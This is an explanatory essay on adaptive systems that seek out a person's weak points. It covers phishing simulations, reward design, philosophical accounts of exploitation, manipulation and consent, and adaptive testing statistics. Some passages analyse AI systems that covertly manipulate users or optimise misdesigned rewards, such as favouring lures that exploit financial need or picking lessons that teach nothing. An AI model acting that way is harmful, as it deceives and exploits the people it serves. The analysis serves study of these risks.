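# AI systems that search for each person's weak points in order to help them

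## How a system finds one person's weak points, and why that can help or harm

Some computer systems search for a person's weak points on that person's behalf. A weak point is a kind of situation in which a particular person fails more often than they need to or would wish to. An adaptive test moves to harder or easier questions until it finds the limit of a pupil's ability. Employers send their staff imitation phishing emails to see who clicks. Training simulators can give a trainee more of whatever went wrong in the last session, and automated exposure therapy presents patients with the things they fear. The operator is the organisation or professional who runs the system and decides what it is for, such as an employer, a school or a clinic.

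People were finding each other's weak points long before computers existed. For example, a boxing coach and a confidence trickster might both discover that a man stops thinking clearly when he is hurried, the coach by crowding him against the ropes and the trickster by telling him that an offer closes tonight. The coach then crowds him again every week until he learns to keep his hands up, while the trickster takes his savings and would prefer that he learn nothing from it.

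Herrmann (2026), in *AI as a Sparring Partner*, reviews how researchers have applied the boxing comparison to AI. A good sparring partner, on this account, pushes trainees to their limits without harming them and does not mind being surpassed. Drawing on earlier writers, Herrmann adds that the partner goes only as far as the trainee is willing to go, adjusts to the trainee's level and gives feedback afterwards. These criteria do not cover how the partner finds the trainee's weak points. A coach and a trickster can use the same method to find them, and a machine can use it on behalf of either.

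### The probing loop

The system keeps a model of the person, which may be no more than a few percentages. It picks a probe, meaning a question, message, task or stimulus that will show whether the person fails. It then records the result, corrects the model, and uses it to pick the next probe.

The system's model of a person can be very crude. *AI-Enabled Serious Games* (Tripathi and Kapralos, 2026) traces adaptive training software back to 1969 and gives an example of an early rule, which slows the presentation by 20% whenever accuracy drops below 70%. For a more elaborate model, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, trained one program on the recorded choices of hundreds of volunteers until it could predict what a person would do next. A second program was then trained on the first, because training it on people would have taken far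 too long. With a live volunteer, the first program only kept a running summary of the volunteer's choices, which the second program used to pick what the volunteer would see next.

An invented example shows how the loop works. Nora is an accounts clerk whose employer runs simulated phishing. The system can send her three kinds of message, each with its own lure (the false story that gets the recipient to click): a supplier's invoice from an address that differs from the real one by a few letters, a notice that a colleague has shared a document, or an offer of an advance on her wages. The system has no data on Nora, so it first estimates her chance of failing each kind from the office averages. After a failure, it moves its estimate for that kind one-fifth of the way towards 100%, and after a success, one-fifth of the way towards zero. It begins by sending each kind once.

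| Probe | What Nora does | Estimated failure rate before | Estimated failure rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier's invoice | Clicks | 30% | 44% |
| Shared document | Reports it | 50% | 40% |
| Advance on wages | Clicks | 40% | 52% |

The same figures can be reversed to give the success probability *p*, the estimated chance that she handles a given probe correctly. For the wage offer, *p* is now 0.48. Three messages are little evidence, and she may have clicked on the invoice because the phone was ringing. The step size of one-fifth is also the designer's choice. With a larger step, the system would learn faster but give more weight to a single bad morning.

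### Reward and purpose

So far, the system in the example could be working for either the coach or the trickster. The fourth message shows which, because the system now chooses its message based on its reward, the number its builders have it make as large as possible. The employer may say that the system's purpose is to protect staff, but only the reward, not that stated purpose, enters the calculation.

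Suppose the system scores one point each time Nora falls for a simulated message. It first sends a wage offer, which it estimates she is most likely to click, at 52%. If she clicks, the estimate rises to 62% and the system sends another wage offer. If she spots it, the estimate drops to 42%, just below the estimate for an invoice, and the system switches to invoices. It keeps targeting whatever she currently seems most likely to fall for. The employer may add embedded training, which is teaching material that appears on screen as soon as an employee falls for a simulated message. A lesson that worked would lower this system's score, so if the system also chose the lessons, it would score highest by choosing one that taught her nothing.

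Suppose instead that the system starts with the same data about Nora but scores each message by how much her failure rate has dropped a month later. It also has to estimate how much each message would help her if it came with a short lesson. Say the invoice lesson would take her failure rate from 44% to 14%, the document lesson from 40% to 30%, and the wage lesson from 52% to 48%. The gains are 30, 10 and 4 points, so the system sends an invoice. Once she reads addresses reliably, she has little left to gain from invoices, so the system moves on to other messages.

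Dezfouli and colleagues tested the first kind of reward on people. In one task, volunteers saw 350 shapes in a row and had to press the space bar for the common kind but not for the rare kind, which made up a tenth of the total. A program rewarded for the volunteers' mistakes could decide when the rare shapes appeared, but not how many there were. It placed more of them towards the end, when people make more mistakes. Volunteers who faced the program made 11.7 errors on average, against 9.5 for those who saw the shapes in random order. The effect was modest, but the program had very little control over the task. This version also had no information about each volunteer, so it was exploiting a weakness that people tend to share.

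The phishing research closest to Nora's case is *Combining Machine Learning and Cognitive Models for Adaptive Phishing Training*, by Cranford, Jabbari and colleagues, although they studied whom to test, while Nora's employer had to decide what to send. They simulated 1,000 employees who learn from the emails they have seen, and compared several ways of choosing who gets a fake phishing email in each of 100 rounds. One method picked the people least likely to recognise phishing. Another, Cog-EV, predicted how much each person would improve at catching fakes, subtracted how much worse they would get at trusting genuine mail, and picked those with the largest difference. The subtraction matters because people who have seen many fakes start to suspect real messages too. Cog-EV was the only method that made all four groups of simulated employees better at telling fake emails from genuine ones.

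A third method in the same study, a machine-learning scheduler, earned one point for every employee who classified an email correctly, so it learned to send the fake phishing emails mostly to people who were already good at spotting them. Performance fell in one group, people who had received few emails but a fairly large share of phishing among them. Cranford and colleagues concluded that the reward needed redesigning. Their ranking of the methods deserves some caution, because Cog-EV made its forecasts with the same theory of memory that drove the simulated employees, and they had not yet run the comparison on people. The scheduler's failure is easier to believe because it follows from how the reward was calculated.

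A reward can fail to serve its purpose without anyone intending harm, even when it is a reward for improvement. Tripathi and Kapralos describe three ways this happens in training software. The system repeats near-identical exercises, so accuracy rises through memorisation. It serves easy, pleasant material because the reward counts time spent. Or it gives so many hints that learners succeed with them and fail without them. Nora's second system could also earn its reward without teaching her anything. If the test a month later uses cruder lures, her failure rate will fall even though she has learned nothing. The later test has to be as hard as the first, use messages she has not seen, and give no help on the screen.

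Outsiders can't be sure what commercial products optimize for. The security-training company KnowBe4 holds a patent, *Systems and methods for artificial model building techniques*, whose abstract describes learning the best design of a simulated campaign "to get a user to perform the requested actions", such as clicking a link. Read literally, this means the system is rewarded when users fail the test. *AIDA Orchestration*, KnowBe4's description of a product that runs the whole loop on each employee, gives the goal as reducing human risk. The two goals are compatible, since a very effective lure may also teach employees well, and a patent abstract is weak evidence of what a product does. KnowBe4 promises that the product will choose whichever action will have the greatest impact on risk, but the description gives no formula for impact.

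### Gaps, habits and vulnerabilities

Nora's three estimates, 44%, 40% and 52%, are close together. The reasons behind them are not.

The invoice exposes a gap in skill. Nobody has shown her which part of an address identifies the sender, and five minutes of teaching would probably fix that. The shared document involves a habitual error. She knows how to check such a notice, but forty arrive every day and she usually opens them on sight, though she happened to look on the day of the test. Repeating the lesson will do little, but practice or fewer notices might help. The wage offer meets a vulnerability, which is a weak point that comes from her circumstances or feelings, such as fear, grief or need for money. She is two months behind with the rent. She may half suspect the message and still click, because she can't afford to ignore a real offer. A lesson about email would not help her pay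 the rent. Unlike the other two tests, this one also made her think for an hour that help was coming.

The loop affects all three because it records only whether she clicked. Tripathi and Kapralos argue that a capable training system should work out why a learner fails, distinguishing a false belief from a slip in a known procedure, and a lasting gap from a passing mistake. They also point out that a system can adapt quickly without doing any of this. Their categories cover Nora's first two weak points but not debt or grief, so a system that sorted errors by these categories alone would probably treat her response to the wage offer as another gap and assign her another lesson.

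If lures that appeal to need or fear produce the strongest response, a system that searches for the highest failure rate will end up using them, even if nobody instructed it to. An operator can prevent this by ruling out certain lures in advance, which requires a person to think about what the lures appeal to.

Vulnerabilities shouldn't be off limits everywhere, though. A patient who enters exposure therapy for a fear of dogs has asked for help with that fear, and a therapist who avoided it would be no use. Nora's case is different because she never asked anyone to work on her rent.

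### Five questions for every case

Whether a search of this kind helps or harms the person depends on the answers to five questions:

1. What earns the reward?
2. Who gains, and how does anyone measure the gain?
3. What did the person know and agree to?
4. What follows a failure?
5. What becomes of the weakness record, the stored data on where and how often the person fails?

The second question is about beneficial challenge, meaning difficulty that leaves a person measurably better off by a standard they accept or would accept. A system can benefit an employer without benefiting the employee. KnowBe4, which sells AIDA, reports that customers using it saw a significant fall in their organisational risk score compared with customers who ran their programmes by hand. But that score measures organisations, and Nora's employer could improve its score while she stayed as easy to defraud at home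 as before. Many organisations also count only clicks, but an analysis of 2.47 million simulated attacks, reported in *Phishing Research Challenges Conventional Security Awareness Testing* (Townsend, 2026), supports counting leaked passwords and reports to the security team.

In the AIDA description, administrators set the limits on how often the system tests people and how much training it assigns. The description mentions no such control for the person being tested, whereas Herrmann's sparring partner stops where the trainee wants to stop. A surprise test usually has to keep the particular lure secret, but an employer can still announce that tests take place and what the tests will never pretend to offer. Some designs use no planted lures. *CyberGLA*, the system in *Enhancing User Resilience Against AI-Augmented Phishing* (2026), scans a user's own inbox, explains the risky messages it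 finds and builds lessons from them. This shows which attacks reach the person, but much less about which ones the person would fall for. What someone knew also affects whether the operator has manipulated them, roughly by getting round their judgment instead of informing it, or exploited them, by using a weak point to gain an unfair advantage over them.

When someone clicks the lure in a simulated test, the result can be a lesson or a note in their personnel file. KnowBe4 (2026) describes a component that automatically assigns training to users who fail. An employer with the same data could instead send their names to a manager, without changing the test.

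The record of a person's weak points remains after the test is over. No system can adapt to one person without some such history, and the machine-learning feature that KnowBe4 (2021) announced used each user's training and phishing history. Nora's file now suggests that she clicks on offers of money. A trainer can use that for a few weeks, but a lender, or a thief who copied the file, could use it for longer. Personal targeting is already cheap without such a record. In *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) had language models write individual lures from what a web search on each recipient's email address turned up, at about $0.03 an email. A web search can turn up Nora's job title and perhaps her hobbies, and the weakness record would add which stories have already worked on her.

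## When using someone's weakness is wrong: accounts of exploitation, manipulation and paternalism

A trainer and a thief could both use Nora's weakness record, so knowing her weaknesses can't be wrong in itself. Philosophers have looked for the wrong in what the person using the weakness gains (exploitation), in how they influence the other person (manipulation), and in who decides what is good for that other person (paternalism). This section tests these accounts on four cases: the boxing coach, the confidence trickster, a therapist who brings a dog to a patient who fears dogs and has agreed to the session, and Nora's employer, who sends her the false wage offer so that she will learn to spot one.

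### Exploitation as an unfair gain

Wertheimer and Zwolinski's *Exploitation* (2001) defines exploiting others as taking unfair advantage of them. The unfairness matters because people blamelessly use one another's weaknesses all the time. A later revision of the same Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry (2001) gives the example of a chess player who attacks a gap in an opponent's defence. The exploiter must also gain something, or at least try to. Senior doctors who insult medical students abuse them but gain nothing, whereas a hospital that works its interns long hours for low pay may well be exploiting them.

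A deal can exploit someone and still benefit them. Suppose a seller charges a hiker lost in the desert $1,000 for a bottle of water, and she agrees because she would rather lose $1,000 than die. Both are better off than if they had never met, though she is worse off than she would be after a fair sale. Alan Wertheimer used such deals to argue that exploitation can benefit both sides, and it follows that neither benefit nor consent settles whether someone has been exploited. The boxing coach may cure a man's panic and still exploit him, if he triples his fee in the week before a title fight because he knows how frightened the man is.

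It is harder to say what makes terms unfair. An equal split of the gains can't be the standard, because if the hiker values her life at $1 million, she takes 99.9% of the gain from the sale and would count as the exploiter. Wertheimer proposed that the fair price is the one a competitive market would set if neither side could take special advantage of the other's poor judgment or unusual need. Critics object that ordinary need affects fair prices too. A woman who forgot her lunch will pay more for a sandwich than she otherwise would, and nobody wrongs her. One can reply that the severity and cause of the need matter, since the case would be different if she were starving or if someone had stolen her lunch. But then the market test is not enough, because we also need a theory of justice to determine which needs count.

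There is no market for false wage offers, so the nearest equivalent is to ask what terms the staff would accept if they understood the tests and did not fear for their jobs. They might well accept fake invoices in return for useful training and a promise that managers will never see who clicked. It is hard to imagine Nora, who is two months behind with the rent, accepting false offers of money on any terms. If the employer also used her clicks as a reason to refuse her a raise, it would gain something that no sensible person would give up for a lesson about email.

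Benjamin Ferguson, whose account the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes, adds a second condition: exploiters must believe, or ought to believe, that their gains wrong the other party. He argues that without this condition exploitation would be everywhere, because most deals are slightly unfair and often neither side knows whom they favour. The condition is hard to apply to software, because a program that scores a point per click has no beliefs about whether it wrongs Nora and doesn't benefit from the point. The operator is the one who gains, and is to blame because they ought to have looked at what the program was sending.

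The main challenge to all this is the non-worseness claim. The water seller had every right to stay at home, and nobody would have blamed him if the hiker had then died. It is hard to see how selling to her at $1,000 could be worse than that, when both of them prefer it and no one else suffers. Most theorists of exploitation doubt the claim. They can point out that a seller who is standing there with the water could just as easily have charged a fair price, so staying at home is the wrong comparison. This shows that the hiker has a complaint, but not quite that overcharging her is worse than never turning up, and a rule against high prices might keep some sellers at home. Even if the claim is true, it doesn't excuse Nora's employer, because it applies only to dealings that both sides consent to, and she never agreed to the wage offer.

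### Three accounts of manipulation

Someone could also wrong Nora without profiting from her, through the way they influence her. Robert Noggle's *Manipulative Actions* (1996) begins with the observation that people who would never assault or rob a friend often manipulate one. According to Noggle's definition, as quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), manipulation is the attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of certain standards. By these standards, a belief should be true, attention should go to what matters for the choice, and an emotion should fit the situation.

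Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Online Manipulation*, object that this picks out the wrong cases. They imagine someone who loves martinis but shouldn't drink. In one version, friends parade martinis in front of him until he gives in. They have made him want what he shouldn't have, but he saw exactly what they were doing, so the choice was his. In the other version, he agrees that he shouldn't drink, and friends who know he worries about his weight post articles about the calories in alcohol where he is likely to see them. He stays sober but never learns why the articles appeared. These friends have manipulated him, even though they improved his decision.

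Susser and colleagues compare manipulation with two forms of influence that leave a person's judgment working. Persuasion openly offers reasons or incentives. Coercion removes every acceptable option but one, though a woman who hands over her purse at gunpoint still understands why she does it. Manipulation interferes with how a person decides, so that she doesn't fully know why she acted. Susser and colleagues argue that this is possible only while she fails to notice, because once she sees that someone is steering her, she can take that into account. They therefore define manipulation as "imposing a hidden or covert influence on another person's decision-making". Under this definition, only the hiding is strictly necessary. Manipulators exploit weak points to make the hidden influence work, and targeting one individual's weak points makes it more effective and more worrying.

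Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, denies that manipulation must be hidden and borrows two counterexamples from other philosophers. A father who doesn't want his daughter to visit New York tells her all weekend that her parents will be sick with fear, until guilt makes her cancel the trip. An employee who wants a promotion openly tempts a rival, a recovering alcoholic, to start drinking again. Nothing in either case is hidden. Susser and colleagues had already considered both examples and answered that a target who couldn't resist was coerced, while one who could resist was merely moved by bad reasons. That answer doesn't seem to fit the alcoholic, who had other acceptable options but was hardly just weighing reasons. Klenk does grant that the hidden-influence view has the advantage of clearly distinguishing manipulation from coercion, and anyone who rejects it needs another way to do so.

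Klenk distinguishes manipulation from other influence by the influencer's attitude to reasons. A manipulator picks a method of influence without regard to whether it shows the target any reason to do, think or feel what the manipulator wants. Klenk first called this carelessness, but renamed it indifference in *Rethinking Manipulation* because "careless" suggests laziness and many manipulators plan with great care.

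The three accounts agree about the trickster and come apart over the others:

| Account | Coach crowds the boxer | Trickster hurries his victim | Therapist brings in a dog | Employer sends a false wage offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noggle: faulty beliefs, desires or emotions | Only if he feints | Manipulation | Arguable | Manipulation |
| Susser and colleagues: hidden influence | No | Manipulation | No | Manipulation, though notice in advance may weaken the charge |
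| Klenk: indifference to reasons | No | Manipulation | No | Depends on how the employer chooses the message |

The therapist is a problem for Noggle's account because she deliberately brings on a fear she knows is out of proportion. Noggle could reply that she is trying to make the fear more proportionate, and that an hour of fright is a step towards that. But the employer could defend Nora's false belief in the same way, since the exercise is meant to teach her to judge such messages correctly in future. A better defence of the therapist is that she introduces no new error. The patient already had the fear and knows what the dog is for, whereas Nora had no false hope of an advance until her employer gave her one.

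Noggle also has to say whose standards count, and his 1996 account uses the influencer's own. Jason Hanna and other philosophers prefer objective standards. If an employer sincerely believes that staff should be afraid of every email, frightening them would not be manipulative on the 1996 account, but it would be by any sensible objective standard.

For Susser and colleagues, whether the employer manipulates Nora depends on exactly what must not be hidden from her. They discuss the graphic health warnings on cigarette packets, which are not manipulative even though few smokers could explain the psychology behind them. It is enough that people can correctly assume why the warnings are there and roughly how they work. An employer who announces that it will send test messages, and why, gives Nora a similar basis for understanding them. But the test works only if she does not realise, when she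 opens the wage offer, that it is one of those messages. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), a study of manipulation in conversations with AI, adopts the hidden-influence view but words it slightly differently, saying that the AI covertly steers the user towards an objective hidden from the user. An announced programme is easier to defend under that wording, since Nora would know the objective, though not which messages serve it.

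Klenk's account is the only one of the three on which the reward makes a direct difference. When the program is rewarded for clicks, click rates fully explain why it sends Nora wage offers, and whether the message shows her a reason for anything plays no part. When it is rewarded for improvement, its choice is at least loosely connected to whether she learns a lesson about sender addresses. But a course of tests that made her afraid of every invoice, without giving her a single reason, could also score well.

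Each account has awkward results. Nagging and peer pressure seem manipulative, but they don't obviously involve a false belief or an unfitting emotion. Noggle's revised account of 2025 handles these cases by counting any induced mistake, including acting against one's own better judgment, though other philosophers doubt that pressure always causes such a mistake. Klenk's account seems to count dressing up for a job interview as manipulation, since a good suit is poor evidence of what someone is like at work. A defender could accept that result and say that such manipulation isn't wrong. Shlomo Cohen goes further and argues that manipulation isn't typically bad, because much of it eases ordinary social life.

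### Influence without clear intentions

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an imaginary algorithm that tests different screens and notifications on users and keeps those that produce more of a target behaviour. It could end up using influences that anyone would call manipulative if a person had chosen them. Nora's click-counting program does the same with lures, keeping the ones that get more clicks.

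Susser and colleagues hold that manipulation requires intentional hiding, so on their account a program that drifts towards wage offers is not itself a manipulator. The employer who decided to disguise the tests could still be one. Noggle's original definition has the same limit, because it defines manipulation as an attempt. Klenk's definition suits a machine better, since we can ask what explains the program's choice of message without asking what the program intends. Other philosophers say that machines manipulate only in a looser sense, or blame a designer who took too little care to prevent it. Blaming the designer may be enough in Nora's case, since someone chose the reward and could have looked at the results.

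This account is less satisfactory for systems whose makers didn't foresee their behaviour. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) name incentives, intent, covertness and harm as the things an investigator would have to measure in such a system.

A system has an incentive to behave in a certain way when that behaviour raises its reward in training. To find an incentive, an investigator can draw a causal diagram and check whether any path from the system's actions to its reward runs through the person's beliefs or habits. In Nora's case the diagram is easy to draw, because the message affects what she believes, which affects whether she clicks, which earns the point. For other systems, it can be unclear what to include. Even when the reward creates no incentive to manipulate, the system may imitate manipulative writing in its training data. A more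 basic problem is that a good teacher's diagram has the same shape, because the path to a reward for Nora's improvement also runs through her beliefs. Carroll and colleagues give the example of a program that chooses the order of maths exercises, which has an incentive to change what pupils believe and would be useless without it.

Intent is meant to distinguish a steady pattern from an accident. Carroll and colleagues discuss one definition on which a system intends an action if it took the action, could have done something else, and judged the action at least as good as any alternative by its own model and goals. The click-counting program meets this definition because it sent the wage offer, could have sent an invoice, and ranked the wage offer first by its own estimates. A spreadsheet could meet it in the same way, so the definition requires much less than a trickster's intent. It is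 hard to apply to a large neural network, though, because an investigator can't simply read the network's model and goals. Carroll and colleagues insist that attributing intent to a system doesn't absolve its designers of responsibility.

Covertness is the degree to which the person is unaware of how the system is trying to change them. Asking people is an unreliable way to measure it, because they are often wrong about how a system works, and the question itself can lead them to agree that something influenced them. It is also not settled what they need to be aware of. Nora might know that tests exist without knowing that a program picks them, or know about the program without knowing that it tends to pick the kinds she fails.

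Judging harm requires comparing what happened with what would have happened otherwise. Nora's failure rate might have fallen anyway as she gained experience, so her starting point is a poor baseline. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* instead measures the shift in a user's beliefs, which gives an early, countable sign of influence, although a good lesson shifts beliefs too. Even with perfect figures, someone would still have to make a value judgment about whether a warier Nora, who also ignores a few genuine messages, is better off. Carroll and colleagues regard this as the main difficulty with harm. Treating every deliberate influence as manipulation wouldn't avoid it, because that would condemn the maths program as well.

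### Paternalism and consent

Paternalism means steering people for their own good without leaving the decision to them. It can serve ends they already have or replace those ends with others. Nora wants to keep her money and her job, and learning to read sender addresses helps her do both. But if her employer decides that she would be better off distrusting every message about money, it has chosen safety for her over answering a real offer in time. Someone who needs money as badly as she does might choose differently. Claiming that she "would accept" this choice if she thought about it properly can hide the fact that her ends have been replaced, because the employer decides what she would conclude.

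Serving a person's own ends doesn't remove every objection either. Massimo Renzo argues that someone who manipulates a friend into reaching the friend's own goal still decides for them whether to pursue it and how. The hard case for this view is a woman who has chosen to leave an abusive partner and is now tempted to go back. If a friend manipulates her into keeping to her decision, it seems perverse to condemn him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out a plausible middle position, which is that the manipulation counts against what the friend did even though other considerations outweigh it, and that he should have used an honest method if one would have worked. On this view, Nora's employer would have to show both that the false offer taught her something and that no open method could have taught her as much.

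Employers can answer that criminals will send Nora false wage offers anyway. People who defend nudges, small changes in how a choice is presented that are meant to improve decisions, argue similarly that every choice has to be presented somehow. The encyclopedia gives a counterexample set on a crowded subway train. Passengers are bound to bump into one another, but that doesn't entitle a man on his way to a job interview to shove a rival out through the closing doors. An employer could fairly reply that the test teaches Nora a good deal, while the shove taught the rival nothing, but this argument rests on the benefit of the test, and the inevitability of crime adds nothing to it.

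Advance consent would be a stronger defence, if people can give it. They can consent only to what they know about, and a lure works only on someone who doesn't recognise it. Carroll and colleagues conclude that covertness prevents a person from consenting to influence. That is right for hidden influence in general, but people can agree to a kind of deception without knowing about each instance. A boxer who spars agrees to feints without being told which punches are false. The encyclopedia likewise lists trickery in games and athletic contests among the forms of manipulation that may not be wrong at all. Nora could agree to a year of fake invoices and fake shared documents, provided that wage offers are excluded and only the trainer sees her results. A consent form that mentioned only "security testing" would hardly cover a false promise of money.

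This is hard to carry over from the gym to the office because a boxer can go home. If refusing would make Nora look careless, or as if she had something to hide, her signature is weak evidence of what she wants. The employer could let staff decline without giving a reason and take an open course instead, or could settle the terms with their representatives. Letting staff decline protects Nora only if nobody keeps a list of those who do. Negotiating the terms gives staff a say as a group, but their representatives can't speak for an employee who dreads a particular lure for a private reason she may not want to explain to anyone.

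Some operators might prefer to ask for users' approval afterwards. Carroll and colleagues think this has promise for social media and other recommender systems. A platform could ask users how much time they would like to spend on it next month, take the answer into account, and later ask whether they approve of how they have changed. An advantage of this proposal is that it relies on what users themselves say. But it assumes that one can compare a person's views before and after a change, which philosophers dispute. The change may also have produced the approval, so a user who has been manipulated could still approve.

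Asking both before and after the tests helps with that problem. If Nora said in January that she wanted to get better at spotting fraud, and says in June, after a full account of every message, that she is glad of the tests, the charm explanation looks weak. Her answer in June is good evidence that the tests helped her, but it isn't consent, because by June she can no longer refuse. Suppose ninety of a hundred employees approve afterwards and ten feel humiliated. The ninety can say the tests were worth it for them, but they can't consent for the ten, and the employer didn't know in January who the ten would be.

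## Adaptive tests: locating the limit of a person's ability

A pupil taking an adaptive test knows that it is a test, so nobody has to deceive her as Nora's employer deceived Nora. She may still leave feeling defeated, because most adaptive tests aim for questions that each person will get wrong about half the time. Test designers chose that figure for statistical reasons, and psychologists have collected a fair amount of evidence on whether it does any harm.

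### Ability and difficulty on one scale

A mark of 15 out of 20 means little until one knows how hard the questions were. Item response theory, the statistical theory behind most adaptive tests, deals with this by placing people and questions on the same scale. Each person has an ability, written θ, and each question has a difficulty, written *b*. In the simplest version, the Rasch model, the success probability depends only on the difference between the two:

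*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(*b* − θ))

When ability equals difficulty, *p* is 0.5. It rises to 0.73 for a question one unit easier and falls to 0.27 for a question one unit harder. The graph of *p* against ability is a logistic curve, an S that is nearly flat at both ends and steepest in the middle. The limit of someone's ability is therefore the difficulty at which they succeed half the time, though they will sometimes miss easier questions and solve harder ones.

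Designers estimate the difficulties in advance from other people's answers. *Computer Adaptive vs. Non-adaptive Medical Progress Testing* (Van Wijk, Donkers and colleagues, 2024) describes a bank of 3,400 questions for Dutch medical students, whose difficulties were estimated from answers to 30 earlier tests. Many tests also give each question a discrimination, *a*, which measures how sharply the question separates people just above its difficulty from people just below. The model then uses *a*(θ − *b*) in place of θ − *b*.

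### Why an uncertain answer is worth most

Suppose one pupil's ability is a tenth of a unit higher than another's. If the weaker pupil has a 50% chance of solving a question, the stronger one has a 52.5% chance. If the weaker pupil has a 2% chance, the stronger one has a 2.2% chance, and it would take a huge number of such questions to tell the two apart.

Statisticians define the information in an answer as the squared slope of the logistic curve divided by the variance of the answer. The slope is how fast the chance of success, *p*, rises with ability, and the variance measures how much luck a right-or-wrong answer contains. Both equal *p*(1 − *p*), so the information does too. With discrimination, *a*, included, it becomes *a*²*p*(1 − *p*), the form that Fink, König and Frey (2024) use in *Methodological aspects of the highly adaptive testing design for PISA*, their proposal for the international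 survey of 15-year-olds' school skills.

The information from each question adds to a total. The standard error, roughly the typical distance between the estimate and the person's true ability, is one divided by the square root of that total. The last column of this table shows how many questions it takes to reduce the standard error to half a unit using only the answers.

| Success probability *p* | Information *p*(1 − *p*) | Share of the maximum | Questions needed |
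|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.250 | 100% | 16 |
| 0.62 | 0.236 | 94% | 17 |
| 0.75 | 0.188 | 75% | 22 |
| 0.02 | 0.020 | 8% | 205 |

The loss of information grows with the square of the distance from 0.5, so it is small near 0.5. Moving from 0.5 to 0.62 loses about 6% of the information, while moving to 0.75, roughly twice as far, loses 25%.

A test that earned a point for every wrong answer, as Nora's first system earned a point for every click, would pick the hardest questions in the bank. A pupil with a 2% chance on each would have to answer 205 of them, getting about four right, to tell the operator as much as 16 well-chosen questions would. A test rewarded for information would avoid both hopeless and trivial questions, because they reveal so little. The 50% rule therefore spares people the worst questions, although it wasn't designed to be kind. A reward for regret, the gap between the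 best achievable result and the learner's own, also rules out impossible tasks, for a different reason that the next section explains.

### One pupil's test

Kimura (2017), in *The impacts of computer adaptive testing from a variety of perspectives*, lists what an adaptive test needs: a calibrated bank, a starting point, a rule for choosing questions, a method of scoring and a rule for stopping. In its basic form the program works like this:

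1. Start from a guess at the person's ability, usually the average.
2. Calculate how much information each unused question would give at the current estimate.
3. Ask the question that would give the most.
4. Re-estimate the ability from all the answers so far.
5. Stop if the standard error is small enough or the test has reached its set length. Otherwise go back to step 2.

Samir, an invented pupil, takes an adaptive maths test. The program has no data on him, so it starts from the assumption that he is probably near the average, with an estimated ability of 0 and a standard error of 1. After each answer, it updates the estimate to the ability that best fits both this assumption and all his answers so far.

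| Question | Difficulty | *p* beforehand | Samir's answer | New estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0 | 0.50 | Right | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.50 | Right | 0.74 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0.51 | Wrong | 0.44 | 0.76 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.51 | Right | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| 5 | 0.7 | 0.50 | Wrong | 0.47 | 0.67 |

Nora's system moved its estimate by the same fraction every time, however much data it already had. Samir's estimate moves by 0.40 after the first answer and by only 0.22 after the fifth, because each new answer is weighed against more earlier ones. Five questions leave a wide margin of error, so his ability could easily be average or well above average. His score also depends on how hard the questions were. Another pupil could get the same three out of five on much harder questions and finish far ahead of him, which makes it difficult for either of them to judge how the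 test is going.

Real tests relax the rule in step 3. A program that chose questions only for the information they provide might give one pupil nothing but algebra, or use its few best questions on everybody until they leaked. In the design by Fink and colleagues, the program therefore assembles a complete imaginary test before each question. This test includes every question the pupil has already answered and meets the survey's rules on content. For reading, it has 36 questions. The program then picks the next question from this test with some randomness, mostly near the start, when the estimate of the pupil's ability is poor anyway.

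Even with such compromises, adaptive tests can be much shorter than fixed ones. Kimura cites studies in which they achieved the same precision with half as many questions or fewer.

### How it feels to miss half the questions

An adaptive test is meant to leave people with about half their answers right, which is a bad mark in most schools. When Kimura surveyed people who had taken one, about 90% called it difficult and about 60% felt discouraged or unsatisfied. They said they were usually satisfied with a score above 76 out of 100 and disappointed with one below 45, so getting half right would bring them close to disappointment. But Kimura's review gives no sample size and no figures for a fixed test, which might have discouraged the same people just as much.

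*Assessing Fluid Reasoning with Computerized Adaptive Testing* (Akhtar, 2024) reports a meta-analysis of 11 studies that found no detectable overall difference between adaptive and fixed tests on a combined measure of motivation and freedom from anxiety. Adaptive tests scored better by 0.06 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.17. Early supporters had expected adaptive tests to feel better than fixed ones, because they would spare weak pupils a string of questions far beyond them and strong pupils the trivial ones.

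The separate results vary widely around the average, from −0.44 to 0.79. According to Akhtar, the most favourable study compared 132 pupils from two different school districts, so differences between the districts may explain its result. The least favourable, *I will probably fail* by Ortner, Weißkopf and Koch, gave 174 students at two German secondary schools either an adaptive or a fixed reasoning test and found more fear of failure in the adaptive group. Nobody had told those students how the test chose its questions. In the largest study, with 12,736 Australian pupils, the difference was 0.02.

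Two of the 11 studies also tried adaptive tests with a success rate above 50%. These easier versions beat fixed tests by 0.22 standard deviations (0.09 to 0.36), and the two studies agreed closely. But there were only two, and a more serious problem is that the meta-analysis did not code how hard the fixed tests were, as *Enjoyable for some, stressful for others* (Wuensch, Frenzel and colleagues, 2025) points out. People may have liked the adaptive test because it was easier than the fixed one, in which case they would have liked an easier fixed test too.

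Wuensch and colleagues studied this with 89 adults, mostly university students, who each took an adaptive and a fixed test of 12 number puzzles. About half took the adaptive test first. Electrodes on the palm recorded skin conductance, which rises when the body is aroused, and after every four puzzles the participants rated their emotions and how hard they found the tasks.

In the 68 people with usable recordings, skin conductance peaked about 0.3 more times a minute during the adaptive test than during the other test, where a typical rate is five or six. The order of the tests made a much larger difference, with about 1.3 more peaks a minute in whichever test came first. Arousal also rises with attention, so the small increase during the adaptive test is not evidence of distress. The 87 people with usable questionnaires reported much the same emotions in both tests. They felt more joy and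 pride, and less anger, frustration and anxiety, in the test they found easier, whether or not it was adaptive.

This fits the idea that difficulty, rather than adaptivity itself, upsets people. The ratings can't confirm it, because people who are already frustrated may call the puzzles hard for that reason. The fixed test was also meant to produce about 50% success in this group, so the experiment compares adaptive and fixed testing fairly but can't measure how much worse a 50% success rate is for people than a higher one.

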